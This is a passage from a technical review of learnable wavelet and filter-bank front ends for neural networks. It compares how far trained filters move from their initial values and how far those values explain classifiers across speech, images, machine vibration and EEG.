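| Trained parts of LEAF | Keywords | Emotion | Language |
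|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 ± 0.1% | 44.0 ± 8.6% | 91.7 ± 0.4% |
| Normalisation only | 95.1 ± 0.2% | 39.7 ± 1.5% | 90.0 ± 2.1% |
| Filters and smoothing only | 94.6 ± 0.1% | 40.1 ± 1.3% | 95.1 ± 1.4% |
| All | 95.2 ± 0.3% | 41.1 ± 1.4% | 91.0 ± 0.6% |

The part that changed most during training did not necessarily improve the results. Training only the normalisation gave a lower average than training nothing on two of the three tasks. The best language result came from training the filters and smoothing, although these parts are said to learn nothing. The plots of filter movement come from networks in which every part was trainable, so the filters may have moved further when the normalisation was frozen.

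The study suggests that the starting filters may already be optimal. But it used only a mel start, so it could not tell whether the mel bank was optimal or training had failed to improve it. Anderson and colleagues found that the linear bank did better than the mel bank on both their tasks, and that the mel bank did not move towards the linear one. This counts against the idea that filters stay where they start because they are optimal.

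Schlüter and Gutenbrunner compared learned and fixed filters on six tasks and found no consistent advantage for the learned ones. The original LEAF scored 91.5 per cent at identifying languages, against 85.6 for a fixed mel bank, but it scored lower at recognising emotions (50.2 against 58.8) and instruments (69.2 against 72.1). These two systems also differed in normalisation. With nearly the same normalisation, learned filters scored 0.2 to 2.1 points higher on four tasks and lower on the other two. Only three of the six differences were larger than the spread between runs, and in one of those the fixed bank scored higher.

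The language result was also unstable. On the validation recordings, the fixed bank beat LEAF by 79.8 to 74.2 per cent, so the ranking depends on how the dataset is divided. *What is Learnt by the LEArnable Front-end (LEAF)?* uses the same collection of recordings, so its one large gain from training the filters may also depend on the division.

### Structured and random wavelets for images

The wavelets in *Parametric Scattering Networks* moved more. The structured start was the traditional bank, whose evenly spaced scales and orientations cover the range of frequencies efficiently. The random start drew each wavelet's width, frequency, orientation and aspect ratio at random. With a simple linear classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the average accuracies were:

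| Start | Wavelets | 100 training images | 1,000 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | Fixed | 36.0% | 53.3% | 65.6% |
| Structured | Learned | 37.8% | 57.4% | 69.6% |
| Random | Fixed | 29.8% | 46.3% | 57.7% |
| Random | Learned | 34.8% | 55.7% | 69.4% |

Random wavelets hurt performance when they were kept fixed, but training them almost eliminated this disadvantage when there were enough images. With the full dataset, training reduced the gap from 7.9 points to 0.2, averaged over ten seeds.

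The two sets of wavelets remained different, however. The study pairs each trained wavelet with its closest counterpart in the structured bank and adds up the differences in their parameters. By this measure, the random banks moved towards the structured bank during training but remained much further from it than the banks that started from it. Two different banks therefore classified the photographs equally well, so the task does not require either particular set of wavelets.

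The same study offers some of the best evidence that learned values respond to data. The wavelets became more selective for orientation when trained on photographs of objects or on chest X-rays, and less selective when trained on textures. Since the structured starting scheme was the same in each case, the designer's choice cannot explain this difference. A plausible reason is that edges matter more for recognising objects than for recognising textures.

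The texture bank moved furthest of the three, but learning its wavelets brought no benefit. A linear classifier scored 66.1 per cent with the learned wavelets and 66.2 per cent with the fixed structured bank. The learning rate may explain part of the movement. For textures, the wavelet parameters had a rate of 0.1, a hundred times the rate for the rest of the network, while the X-ray networks used 0.01 throughout. These networks used gradient descent without Adam's rescaling, so a higher rate directly lengthens each step.

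### Free filters that start as wavelets

In the scattering networks of Zhang and colleagues, every filter entry can change, so the danger is that the filters stop being wavelets, rather than that they stay at their starting values. The researchers penalized movement by a constant λ times the distance between the current filter entries and their starting values, and tried λ = 0, 0.1 and 1.

The zero-frequency check measures how strongly a trained filter responds to a constant offset, relative to its overall response. Filters that started from random values routinely failed this check, so they cannot be interpreted as wavelets. Filters that started as wavelets typically kept a much smaller response to the offset, and a larger penalty reduced it further. The worst filter in each network drifted further as the training set grew, though the penalty limited the drift.

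To compare a filter with its best-fitting Morlet wavelet, Zhang and colleagues divide the size of the difference between the two by the size of the filter and call the result ρ. A ρ of 0 means the filter is exactly a Morlet wavelet, and at ρ = 0.3 the difference has 9 per cent of the filter's energy. Filters that moved less had a smaller ρ on all four image datasets.

They also compare filters that started as wavelets with filters that started at random and moved equally far during training. The filters that started as wavelets ended closer to the Morlet family, and the paper infers that they are wavelet-like for some reason beyond having moved little. This comparison is weak because the random filters started far from the Morlet family. A better control would add random changes to the original wavelets, equal in size to the changes made by training. If the trained filters were closer to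 the Morlet family than the randomly changed ones, training would be favouring wavelet shapes.

The best-fitting wavelets also show how far orientation, frequency and width shifted. At λ = 1, the shifts were close to zero on every dataset. Without the penalty, they were substantially larger on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, EuroSAT, which contains satellite images, they were small at every setting. The accuracies below are for full training sets. DTD contains photographs of textures, and MINC-2500 contains photographs of materials.

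| Dataset | Wavelets fixed | Wavelet start, λ = 0 | Wavelet start, λ = 0.1 | Wavelet start, λ = 1 | Random start, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD | 35.4% | 43.3% | 42.3% | 40.8% | 34.1% |
| EuroSAT | 87.1% | 94.5% | 93.2% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| MINC-2500 | 40.6% | 57.2% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 55.4% |

Keeping the filters readable therefore lowered accuracy, by as much as 7 points on MINC-2500. The drop almost disappeared with very little training data. On a tenth of DTD, for example, the network scored 19.3 per cent without the penalty and 19.1 per cent with λ = 1.

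On EuroSAT, training raised accuracy from 87.1 to 94.5 per cent, while the orientations, frequencies and widths of the fitted wavelets hardly changed. Most of the improvement must have come from elsewhere, such as changes in filter shape that a Morlet fit misses or the new connections that let the network mix information across channels. Comparing only the wavelet parameters before and after training would therefore miss most of what improved the classifier.

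A filter's closeness to its starting values is also a poor indicator of whether the classifier uses it. As with the scales discussed earlier, a filter whose output the later layers do not use gets no gradient from the classification error. Here the penalty also holds it exactly where it began, so it ends as a perfect Morlet wavelet with ρ = 0. A filter on which the decision depends heavily is more likely to have moved. The cleanest wavelets in a trained network may therefore be the ones the classifier does not use, even though a small ρ means that "a wavelet at this frequency and orientation" describes them accurately.

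### Why do the filters move so little?

If the scales and translations move little during training, the starting values may already have been good. In that case the learned values at least suit the task, even though the designer chose them. Another possibility is that better values exist but the gradients were too weak or inconsistent to move the filters towards them. The filter bank may also be redundant, so that many different arrangements work equally well and no one set of values is best.

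In some cases, filters barely move during training because their starting values are good. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the original wavelets already suited the EuroSAT images, and a mel bank is unsurprisingly hard to beat on speech after decades of use in audio. But poor filters can also stay near their starting values. The random bank of Anderson and colleagues moved only 0.23 on the speech task and remained the worst of the four.

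Anderson and colleagues favour the second explanation, a failure of optimisation. They argue that if training worked as intended, all four initialisations would lead to similar performance. A filter's gradient is almost zero for sounds far outside its passband, so it does not push a filter at 1,700 Hz towards 3,900 Hz, even if the filter would be more useful there.

Small optimiser steps are probably not the reason the centre frequencies stay near their starting values. Zeghidour and colleagues trained LEAF with Adam for a million batches at a learning rate of 0.0001. If the optimiser works in the units of LEAF's formula, each step can change a centre frequency by about 1.6 Hz at 16,000 samples per second. A filter could then cross the whole frequency range in 5,000 steps if its gradients always pointed the same way. The widths would change much more slowly, because the formula expresses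 σ in samples and each step changes it by about a ten-thousandth of a sample. A filter near the bottom of the mel bank has a σ of about 120 samples, so a 10% change would take about 120,000 steps in one direction. Small changes in width may therefore reflect the choice of units more than the task.

Schlüter and Gutenbrunner raised the learning rate of the front end to make its filters change more. Some of its parameters then converged, but classification got worse, so changing the filters more is not enough to improve it. The result does not prove that the original filters were better, because a higher rate can disturb the later layers while they are still adapting.

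*Learning neural audio features without supervision* (Yadav and Zeghidour, 2022) trained 64 filters from mel and random starts, three times each. When the networks learned from labels, the centre frequencies kept a layout similar to their initial one. (The paper's introduction states that the filters converged to similar configurations regardless of their start, but its detailed results do not support this.) Other networks learned without labels, by matching short clips from the same recording. LEAF's filters then moved much further, even from a mel start, and the random starts ended up with almost evenly spaced frequencies. The design of the filters therefore does not prevent them from moving, but training on labels has only a weak effect on them.

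Here too, the filters alone did not account for the gain in accuracy. Yadav and Zeghidour then tested the networks trained without labels on recognising spoken commands, adding only a linear classifier. LEAF scored 75.0 per cent when its filters started from mel values and about 76 per cent when they started from random values, compared with 61.2 per cent for a fixed mel filterbank. When they froze the loudness normalisation and trained everything else, the scores fell to between 57.4 and 63.6 per cent.

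Redundancy has the most direct support, from an experiment that varied the number of filters. *Exploring Filterbank Learning for Keyword Spotting* (2020) had found no significant difference in general between learned and hand-designed filters, and suggested that the filters' outputs might contain more information than the task needs. López-Espejo, Shekar and colleagues (2022), in *Filterbank Learning for Noise-Robust Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting*, tested this idea by making the bank smaller. Their filters are free weights applied to a spectrogram, not wavelets, and start from a mel bank. They trained every system five times. The average accuracies, with the learned filters regularised by randomly dropping connections in training, were:

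| Filters | Fixed mel | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 82.0% | 82.3% |
| 8 | 76.8% | 79.1% |
| 5 | 74.0% | 76.9% |

With 40 filters the difference was not significant, but with fewer than ten, learning began to help. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which 40 overlapping filters could compensate for one another's movements but three could not.

Training had also changed the filters in an interpretable way. They suppressed sound near 2.7 and 4.3 kHz, where the F-16 cockpit noise used in training has strong peaks. López-Espejo and colleagues saw similar shapes in larger filter banks, where learning the filters did not clearly improve accuracy. These changes reflected the training noise rather than the keywords, and none of the test recordings contained F-16 noise.

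Redundancy also explains why the differently arranged wavelets in *Parametric Scattering Networks* did equally well, and why three of the four banks that Anderson and colleagues trained were within 0.3 points of each other on birds. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025), an image study, reports a similar result for a network built from eight filter shapes. When training could also adjust the filters' scales, the scales moved away from the values that theory predicted, but accuracy was 82.61 per cent, only 0.06 points higher than with everything frozen.

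But redundancy cannot explain the speech results from the random start. If every arrangement worked equally well, the bank with the random start would have matched the linear bank's AUC of 0.858, but it reached only 0.759. Redundancy probably explains most of the small movements in large banks, and weak or misleading gradients probably explain why training fails to repair a very bad bank. Redundancy can also contribute to weak gradients, since a change that hardly affects the error produces hardly any gradient.

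Repeating the experiment of Anderson and colleagues with five filters and many random starts would help to distinguish redundancy from failed optimisation. If redundancy is the main cause, these small banks should converge, whereas failed optimisation should leave them scattered. A later section discusses results from GREEN, which include repeated starts with only ten wavelets.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

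Filters with no prescribed shape can learn a sensible frequency layout without starting from one. *Regularizing Learnable Feature Extraction for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) uses a front end with 150 randomly initialized filters of this type, each 16 milliseconds long. *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR* (2025) examines trained filters of the same type alongside its own design. In both papers, the first layer had become a set of bandpass filters much like a gammatone bank, which imitates the filtering in the inner ear. This is better evidence that speech itself favours a particular arrangement of frequencies than any of the LEAF experiments provide.

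The order of the filters also depended on the next layer. In the new design, centre frequencies rose or fell in sequence across neighbouring filters, while in the older one the order looked random. *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR* attributes this to the small two-dimensional filters that follow, which combine adjacent channels. Some of the older front end's filters also appeared to be unused, but a list of centre frequencies would still include them.

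The amount of training data also matters. In *Phonetic Error Analysis of Raw Waveform Acoustic Models* (2026), a fixed filter bank made fewer errors than a learned front end on nearly every class of speech sound when both were trained on a small collection of recordings. After pretraining on a larger collection, the learned front end made fewer errors on most classes. This resembles the image results, in which random wavelets caught up only when trained on the full dataset. Starting values are therefore likely to influence the final values more when datasets are small, as is common in medicine and machine diagnosis.

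Designers still rely on starting values based on prior knowledge. *ISAC* (2025), which presents an auditory filter bank for neural networks, cites earlier evidence that learned front ends benefit from starting values based on human hearing. *Layerwise Tunable Lifting Scheme for the Convolutional Neural Network* (2026) calls proper initialisation crucial and starts from known wavelets. Some of its models take their starting values from other trained models, so at least two earlier sets of choices influence their final coefficients.

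*Digital Twin--Driven Adaptive Wavelet Strategy for Efficient 6G Backbone Network Telemetry* (2026) learns wavelets with as few as 20 parameters to compress measurements from communication networks. Training was faster when it started from the Haar wavelet, the simplest standard wavelet, than when it started from random values, but the final performance was identical. This suggests that a very small transform is less likely to get stuck at a poor solution during training. However, the task is not classification, and the two starting points could have led to different wavelets that perform equally well.

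Other researchers have built front ends that adapt while they run, instead of learning better fixed values. *Adaptive Per-Channel Energy Normalization Front-end for Robust Audio Signal Processing* (2025) makes the loudness normalisation adaptive, which is the part of LEAF that changed most in training. *Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?* (2025) compares learned but static filters with a front end that adjusts to the incoming sound. Such a front end may cope better with changing noise, but a single list of trained values can't describe what it does to every recording.

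## What has been read from trained networks for machines and sound

Researchers who train a wavelet layer on real recordings of machines or sound usually judge the learned filters by indirect signs, such as higher accuracy or a resemblance to something engineers already know.

### WaveletKernelNet on bearings and gears

Li and colleagues tested WaveletKernelNet on three kinds of machine part. The first was a roller bearing on a laboratory rig. The network had to recognise seven conditions, one healthy and six with damage in different places, such as the cage or the inner ring. The researchers recorded two minutes of vibration for each condition, cut the recordings into windows of 1,000 samples, and randomly assigned 52,318 windows to training and 13,083 to testing. The second part was a helical gear, also in seven conditions, six of them with worn or cracked teeth. The third was a bevel gear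 in an aircraft engine, in four conditions and at three speeds.

The networks differed only in their first layer, which used either wavelets (of one of three shapes), ordinary free filters or sine functions. The bearing accuracies are averages of 20 runs.

| Recordings | Laplace | Morlet | Mexican hat | Ordinary filters | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings | 99.91% | 92.85% | 92.61% | 89.59% | 86.72% |
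| Helical gears | 97.59% | 95.15% | 94.72% | 83.45% | 77.21% |
| Bevel gears, 500 rpm | 98.85% | 87.48% | 87.86% | 80.58% | 86.41% |
| Bevel gears, 2,000 rpm | 98.65% | 97.98% | 95.20% | 94.58% | 88.92% |
| Bevel gears, 3,900 rpm | 99.42% | 94.89% | 96.25% | 91.97% | 81.49% |

On average, the Laplace network misclassified about 12 of the bearing test windows and the Morlet network about 935. The two networks were trained the same way on the same data and differ only in the mother wavelet, which the designers chose. That choice accounts for 7.1 points of the 10.3-point accuracy gap between the Laplace network and the ordinary one. Li and colleagues did not test a wavelet bank with frozen scales, so these results don't show whether learning the scales helped, or by how much.

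The 16-sample filters may explain part of the Morlet's disadvantage, because they are too short to hold a complete Morlet wavelet below about 19 kHz. The size of the Laplace advantage may also depend on the machine. *TFN* tests the Morlet and Laplace versions of WaveletKernelNet on an aerospace flywheel bearing and finds that both perform close to, or slightly better than, a network with an ordinary first layer.

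### What the accuracy figures can support

The ordinary network's averages may also be low because its accuracy varied widely between training runs. Li and colleagues report variances of 0.041 for the ordinary network on bearings, 0.081 on helical gears, and 0 for the wavelet networks on both, but they don't state the units. If the units were squared percentage points, the zeros would mean that the standard deviation of the error count across 20 separately trained networks was less than three windows out of 13,083, which is hard to believe. If accuracy is instead a fraction between 0 and 1, the ordinary network's standard deviation was 20 percentage points on bearings and 28 on helical gears.

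Spreads that large suggest that a few of the ordinary networks failed to train. On helical gears, for example, three runs at chance level and 17 runs at 95.7 per cent would give the printed average and a variance of 0.084. If so, the ordinary network did slightly better than the Morlet and Mexican hat networks whenever it trained properly. The advantage of those two wavelets would then be more reliable training, which is useful to an engineer but doesn't show which frequencies matter.

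Splitting the windows at random may have raised all the scores. Each window lasts about 10 milliseconds, and four fifths of the windows were used for training, so a typical test window had a 96 per cent chance of having at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. If each condition came from a single bearing in a single recording, as the description suggests, a network could also score well by recognising the recording, for instance from how that bearing was mounted. Testing on a different damaged bearing would rule this out.

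Even an accuracy gain that survived such a test would not mean that the learned scales faithfully explain the classifier's decisions. Restricting the first layer to one waveform can raise accuracy by giving the network fewer ways to fit noise, whichever frequencies it then uses. The scales of an inaccurate classifier could also help explain its errors. Tang, Ren and colleagues (2026) also distinguish accuracy from explanation in their review, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Rotating Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, and add that an explanation of a model does not prove what caused a fault.

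### An interpretation based on one signal

Li and colleagues base their case for interpretability on two sets of plots and an argument. The plots show the first layer's output for one bearing signal passed through each trained network, and the filters before and after training. The argument is that the Laplace wavelet has the same form as the impacts that a fault produces.

In the plots of the output, the Laplace layer marks the impact most clearly, which the researchers say can explain why it performs best. But they also report that the ordinary and sine layers concentrate on the impact more than the Morlet and Mexican hat layers do. If a clear response to impacts explained accuracy, the ordinary and sine networks should have beaten the Morlet and Mexican hat networks on bearings, but they were the two least accurate. The plots also use a single signal, so they cannot show whether the response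 differs between a cracked ring and a damaged cage, a difference the classifier has to detect.

The plotted filters keep their wavelet shape, but the formula guarantees this for any data, apart from the effects of truncation. The learned values would be the useful information. Li and colleagues do not report them, so a reader cannot convert them to hertz and compare them with the machine's vibration frequencies.

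The argument about impacts is the most convincing of the three. The Laplace network was the most accurate on every dataset, as we would expect if it were right. But the reasoning is partly circular, because for the aircraft gears, Li and colleagues take high accuracy as a sign that the wavelet matches the vibration and later use the match to explain the accuracy. They could have measured the match separately by correlating each trained filter with recorded impacts. Even then, the argument would support the designers' choice of mother wavelet more than the scales found in training.

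Zhuang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A Knowledge-Guide Data-Driven Model with Selective Wavelet Kernel Fusion Neural Network*, take the same idea further. Their gearbox network has sine, Mexican hat and Laplace filters, intended for steady rhythms, impacts and the decay after an impact. For each recording, a separate part of the network gives each filter type a weight between 0 and 1 and drops any type whose weight is 0.65 or less. A filter can therefore have a learned scale but play no part in a particular decision, so the weights would be a better guide than the scales to what the network uses, at least for the types it drops. Zhuang and colleagues base their claim of "prior interpretability" on the design. They too divided their windows at random.

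### Comparing filters with a machine's own frequencies

Engineers often know something about the frequencies of a damaged machine, which makes a more direct check possible. A damaged bearing has two kinds of characteristic frequency. The rollers strike the defect at a rate that depends on the rotation speed, and each strike makes the machine ring at a frequency that depends mainly on its structure. If there are 100 strikes a second and the machine rings at 3,000 Hz, a filter centred on 3,000 Hz picks up the ringing, and the strength of its output rises and falls 100 times a second. The later layers have to extract the strike rate from this variation.

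The strike rate helps an engineer locate the damage, because rollers pass a point on the inner ring and a point on the outer ring at different rates. The ringing may be much the same for damage to either ring. So a learned centre frequency of 3,000 Hz could match a real resonance without showing how the network tells the two faults apart. The short filters in WaveletKernelNet could match ringing but not a strike rate of 100 Hz.

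*TFN* (2022) reports one of the more systematic comparisons between trained filters and machine vibration. Before the experiments, it hypothesizes that training will move the filters towards the frequency bands that carry most of the information in the data. It then averages the frequency responses of eight trained filters and compares the average with the spectrum of the recordings. One version of the network learns only each filter's frequency. Another uses chirplets, whose frequency can change over the length of the filter, and a third uses Morlet wavelets with a learned scale.

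On a public bearing dataset with four strong frequency bands, the chirplet network's filters had peaks in all four and nowhere else. The filters of the network that learned only frequencies had peaks in the same four bands and two more outside them. The results were similar for a gearbox and for the aerospace bearing. These comparisons are better evidence than the plots from WaveletKernelNet, because the filters could have failed to match the spectrum.

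Unlike the other two networks, the Morlet network's average response changed little during training and showed only one barely visible peak. Yet it classified about as well as they did. *TFN* suggests that the varying widths of the wavelets blur the bands, and calls this version less interpretable. It may also be that the classifier can succeed without filters that line up with the strong bands. Results from the ordinary networks support this, since their responses rose in only one of the four bands, although, according to *TFN*, most models score close to 100 per cent on recordings of this kind.

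The bands in this comparison are also the ones with the most energy, which need not be the ones that distinguish the faults. A fairer test would compare the filters with the differences between the classes' spectra. The averaging also gives all eight filters the same weight, regardless of how the later layers use them. *TFN* reports that chirplets widen when they capture no useful information, so filters that contribute little may be barely visible in the plot.

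More recent papers make similar claims, often with weaker support. *WaveletInception Networks for on-board Vibration-Based Infrastructure Health Monitoring* (2025) describes a learned wavelet transform that splits a vibration signal into frequency bands, and says the design "ensures physical interpretability". The network's next layer is a learned mixture of those bands, so the wavelet filters alone cannot show which band matters.

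Zhu, Long and Yuan (2026), in *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization*, use 32 Morlet filters with separately learned frequencies and widths, and say that training adapts them to the frequencies of the faults. They test how well the network recognises known faults and rejects unknown ones, but not whether the filters adapt in this way. The starting frequencies are evenly spaced, about 190 Hz apart for recordings made at 12,000 samples per second, so almost any resonance would have a filter within 100 Hz of it before training. As in the synthetic tests, finding a filter near a resonance after training would therefore prove little unless training had moved it there.

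In their review, Tang and colleagues summarise several studies that do report a match between learned wavelets and frequencies associated with faults. In one, which used bearings from a laboratory rig and an aircraft engine, the learned wavelet filters lined up in plots with the bearings' fault frequencies. In another, the learned functions lined up with the multiples of the rotation rate that are associated with faults. But Tang and colleagues warn against inferring a physical match from plots on a single laboratory dataset, and recommend checking for the match under different operating conditions and with different sensors.

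Changing the machine's speed would be an especially good check, because strike rates rise in proportion to the rotation rate while resonances stay roughly the same. Zhu and colleagues already train on one speed and test on another. In two of their tasks the speed rises from 900 to 1,500 revolutions a minute, which raises every strike rate by two thirds. A filter tuned to a strike rate would be at the wrong frequency, but one tuned to a resonance would still work. Training separate networks at the two speeds and comparing their filters would show whether each filter was tuned to a strike rate or a resonance.

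### A clear gain in detecting arc faults

Windows can be split between training and testing by recording instead of at random. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Arc-Fault Detection Using Stage-Wise Alignment and Feature Fusion*, detect electric arcs in farm wiring, which occur when current jumps a gap and can start a fire. They made 1,066 recordings of the current drawn by five kinds of equipment, such as fans and lamps, with and without arcing. They cut these into 522,340 windows that overlap by 90 per cent, but kept all the windows from one recording together, so the 214 recordings used for testing were new to the network.

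A network with trainable filters derived from Morlet wavelets and chirplets reached 99.16 per cent accuracy (standard deviation 0.07 points over five runs), compared with 97.32 per cent (0.11 points) for a network using a fixed wavelet transform. Chance variation between runs does not explain this gain. Combining the wavelets with a learned version of the Fourier transform raised the accuracy to 99.92 per cent.

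It is less clear that the learned frequencies produced the gain. The trainable version also learns how much to amplify each filter's output, then smooths and compresses it. Jeon and colleagues do not report a version that keeps these steps but freezes the wavelets. In LEAF, the sound front end described earlier, most of the improvement seemed to come from this kind of loudness adjustment.

Jeon and colleagues do not interpret the learned filters, and the centre frequencies would be hard to interpret because the network applies each filter at several dilations, which means spacing out its entries. If the gaps hold zeros, as is usual, the spaced-out filter passes several frequencies instead of one. At a million samples per second, a filter centred on 100 kHz and spaced out by a factor of four would pass 25, 225, 275 and 475 kHz equally strongly, instead of the 100 kHz that its parameter suggests.

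### Speech filters that resemble a mel bank

Khan and Yener also tested their wavelet layer on TIMIT, a collection of spoken sentences in which experts have labelled each phone, or individual speech sound. They rebuilt an earlier convolutional network, replacing its 41 mel filters with the wavelet layer. They trained it on 3,696 sentences and tested how well it identified 39 kinds of phone in another 192. Its phone error rate was 18.1 per cent, compared with 18.9 per cent for the original network. The best earlier network in their comparison had an error rate of 16.5 per cent.

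This is respectable for a network that had to learn its own filters. But Khan and Yener report only one result for each network, so the 0.8-point gap could be due to chance. They also changed the optimiser to Adam, which could have helped by itself.

They then plotted ten of the learned wavelets and reported that they closely resembled mel filters in shape and spacing. The resemblance in shape cannot be very close. By the usual formula, a mel filter near 1,000 Hz in a bank of 41 that reaches 8,000 Hz is about 100 Hz wide at half its peak. A Mexican hat wavelet with its peak at 1,000 Hz is about 1,160 Hz wide, and no choice of scale can make it narrower without moving the peak. Both kinds of filter get wider as the frequency rises, but the wavelets' formula makes this true of them before any training.

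The mel-like spacing could be evidence of learning. Khan and Yener's procedure usually starts with filters evenly spaced in hertz. If the speech network started that way, training would have moved its filters in a consistent direction. But their paper does not show the network's starting filters. Comparing them with the trained filters would be useful because the LEAF banks described earlier largely kept their starting layouts on speech.

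Even a perfect match with the mel scale would be weak evidence about what the classifier uses. Engineers use mel filters for many speech tasks, from recognising words to identifying the speaker, because they describe speech well in general. The same filters would suit a network that relied mostly on vowels below 1,000 Hz and one that relied mostly on hissing consonants at several thousand hertz, so a match would make either explanation plausible without showing which is right.

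Learned scales would be most valuable where no good hand-made filters exist. Khan and Yener chose the Haptics data for this reason, and their network with seven wavelets had an error rate of 42.5 per cent, compared with 44.9 per cent for the next best method. They do not report the scales the network learned from these data, so the experiment supports using the layer for classification but does not show which frequencies matter in the recordings.

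### Bathroom sounds, class by class

Chowdhury and colleagues go further with SincDPNet by examining how strongly each learned filter responds to each class of sound. The filters are band-pass sinc functions, not wavelets, but the same questions apply. The evaluation is stricter than in most of the machine studies, using recordings from three bathrooms for training, a fourth for choosing between models and a fifth for testing. Existing networks scored between 69.3 and 76.7 per cent under these conditions, although they had scored nearly perfectly when clips were divided at random.

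The learned filters lie close together at low and middle frequencies and are sparse at high ones. Flushing, showers and bathroom taps excite nearly the same filters, and the compact network often confuses these sounds. Chowdhury and colleagues also found that the more two classes overlapped in their spectra, the more often the network tended to confuse them, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Seven classes give only 21 pairs, and if those pairs were independent, the correlation would narrowly miss the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. The overlap was also measured from the sounds, not from the learned filters, so it shows more about how hard the sounds are to separate than about how the network separates them.

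As with WaveletKernelNet, the form of the filters seems to matter more than their learned values. The compact SincDPNet scored 0.661 on macro-F1 and a similar small network with free filters scored 0.612. Freezing the cutoffs cost only 0.007, as noted at the start. (In their discussion, Chowdhury and colleagues put the benefit of learning the cutoffs at 0.027, which does not agree with their own table.)

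The compact network recognised only 8.2 per cent of basin tap clips and labelled most of the rest as a bathroom tap or a shower. The plots of filter activity would lead a reader to expect better, because the basin tap activates its own distinct group of filters in the first layer. Chowdhury and colleagues do not say which of their models the plots describe. If they describe the compact network, its first layer separated this sound from the others, but the later layers did not use the difference.

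A larger SincDPNet recognised 85.2 per cent of the same clips, but it had 59 filters instead of 25 and larger later layers, so either change could explain the difference. To find out which, one could freeze the compact network's 25 filters and train larger layers on top of them. If the basin tap then became recognisable, the filter outputs already contained the information needed to recognise it.

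## What has been read from trained networks for brain signals

Researchers usually divide the scalp voltages in electroencephalography (EEG) recordings into delta (1–4 Hz), theta (4–8 Hz), alpha (8–13 Hz), beta (13–30 Hz) and gamma (above 30 Hz) bands.

A learned frequency in one of these bands could become part of a biomarker, a measurement that indicates a disease or the effect of a drug. Hospitals can compare biomarker values only if they compute them the same way, so a biomarker needs an exact definition, such as the power between 8 and 10 Hz at three named electrodes. Paillard and colleagues, who designed GREEN with biomarkers in mind, point out that regulators require reproducible measurement and that simple procedures are more likely to work in a large trial at many hospitals.

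### GREEN with fixed and learned wavelets

The team tested GREEN on three collections of recordings from more than 5,000 people. The first has recordings from 2,993 patients, which experts had labelled normal or abnormal. The second has 1,274 recordings from psychiatric patients, with eyes open and closed. The third has recordings from 1,155 people who were healthy, had mild impairment or had dementia.

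GREEN computes the covariances between all the signals filtered by its Gabor wavelets. With 21 electrodes and 10 wavelets, this gives a 210 × 210 matrix. The next layer reduces the 210 filtered signals to 64 weighted combinations, which takes 64 × 210 = 13,440 weights, compared with 20 parameters for the wavelets. Each combination can mix electrodes and frequencies, so after this layer no value in the network corresponds to a single wavelet. A second, similar layer reduces the 64 combinations to 32. The network then takes logarithms relative to a running average over the training data and passes the result to ordinary layers.

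The baseline was a linear model with 49 fixed Morlet wavelets between 1 and 64 Hz. One version of GREEN kept these 49 wavelets and added a hidden layer. Another replaced them with 10 learned wavelets.

| Task | 49 fixed wavelets and a hidden layer, against the baseline | 10 learned wavelets, against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Slightly better, not significant | Larger improvement |
| Eyes open or closed | No significant gain | Significant gain |
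| Healthy, impaired or dementia | No significant gain | Significant gain |
| Normal or abnormal recording | Significant gain | Significant gain, similar to fixed |
| Sex | Significant gain | No gain; fixed did better |

These results come from 100 random splits of the data, which are not independent because they share most of their people. Paillard and colleagues accounted for this with a corrected test, which makes the standard error about five times larger, so the significant gains are unlikely to be due to chance in how they split the data.

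It is less certain that learning the frequencies produced the gains. The learned version also has fewer wavelets and a second mixing layer, and either difference could help or hurt. On sex prediction, for instance, the 49 fixed wavelets may have done better because they cover the spectrum more finely than 10. Freezing the 10 wavelets at their starting values, and changing nothing else, would separate the effect of learning from the effects of the other two differences.

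### How few wavelets are enough

Paillard and colleagues also trained banks of 1 to 15 wavelets, with five random starts for each size. They looked for the smallest bank whose average score came within one standard deviation of the score with 15. Two or three wavelets were enough to tell open eyes from closed ones and to perform one of the two diagnostic tasks. The paper identifies that task as dementia in the text but as the normal-or-abnormal task in a figure caption. Predicting age or sex required more wavelets.

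The contrast with the baseline's 49 wavelets is striking but a little unfair, because the baseline may not need all 49. Paillard and colleagues cite earlier work in which accuracy with fixed wavelets levelled off once the bank reached a certain size. Three fixed wavelets at sensible frequencies, such as 2, 10 and 30 Hz, would be a fairer baseline.

The small bank matters more for interpretation than for efficiency. In the baseline, each wavelet's frequency is only 9 per cent higher than the last, so removing any one of them would probably change little, and a wavelet's presence is almost no evidence that it is important. With three wavelets, if the later layers ignored one, a bank of the other two would perform just as well. So if banks of two perform worse, each of the three must contribute something.

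This argument links the parameters to their use without examining the later layers, which was not possible with any of the large banks for sound or machines. It can still fail if training a bank of two wavelets gets stuck at poor frequencies that a bank of three avoids, though five random starts make that less likely. The cutoff of one standard deviation is also loose, and it depends on how much the scores varied on a single test set. The argument can show that the network needs a wavelet, but not what the network uses it for.

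The frequencies in these small banks were often between 1 and 2 Hz or in the alpha band, whatever the task. Paillard and colleagues note that alpha activity is strong and easy to measure in people who are awake, which may explain why it appears so often. But a frequency that helps predict age, detect dementia and tell whether the eyes are open gives little information about what is specific to any one of them.

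### The eyes-closed network

Researchers have known since the discovery of EEG that closing the eyes strengthens the alpha rhythm at the back of the head. The eyes-open task is therefore close to a synthetic test with a known answer, but it uses real recordings.

In the network with three wavelets, one wavelet settled near 9 Hz from a random start, as expected, and it had the narrowest bandwidth of the three. Under the Morlet rule, the wavelet with the lowest frequency would have had the narrowest bandwidth, so this width must come from training or from the random start. A narrow filter makes sense here because it separates the alpha rhythm from activity at nearby frequencies.

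Paillard and colleagues also mapped the power that this wavelet picked up at each electrode, and found the pattern typical of alpha at the back of the head. This map is weaker evidence that the network uses the rhythm than the argument from the size of the bank, because the map comes from the wavelet's output, before the later layers. Any 9 Hz filter of similar width would produce much the same map from these recordings, even if the later layers did not use its output.

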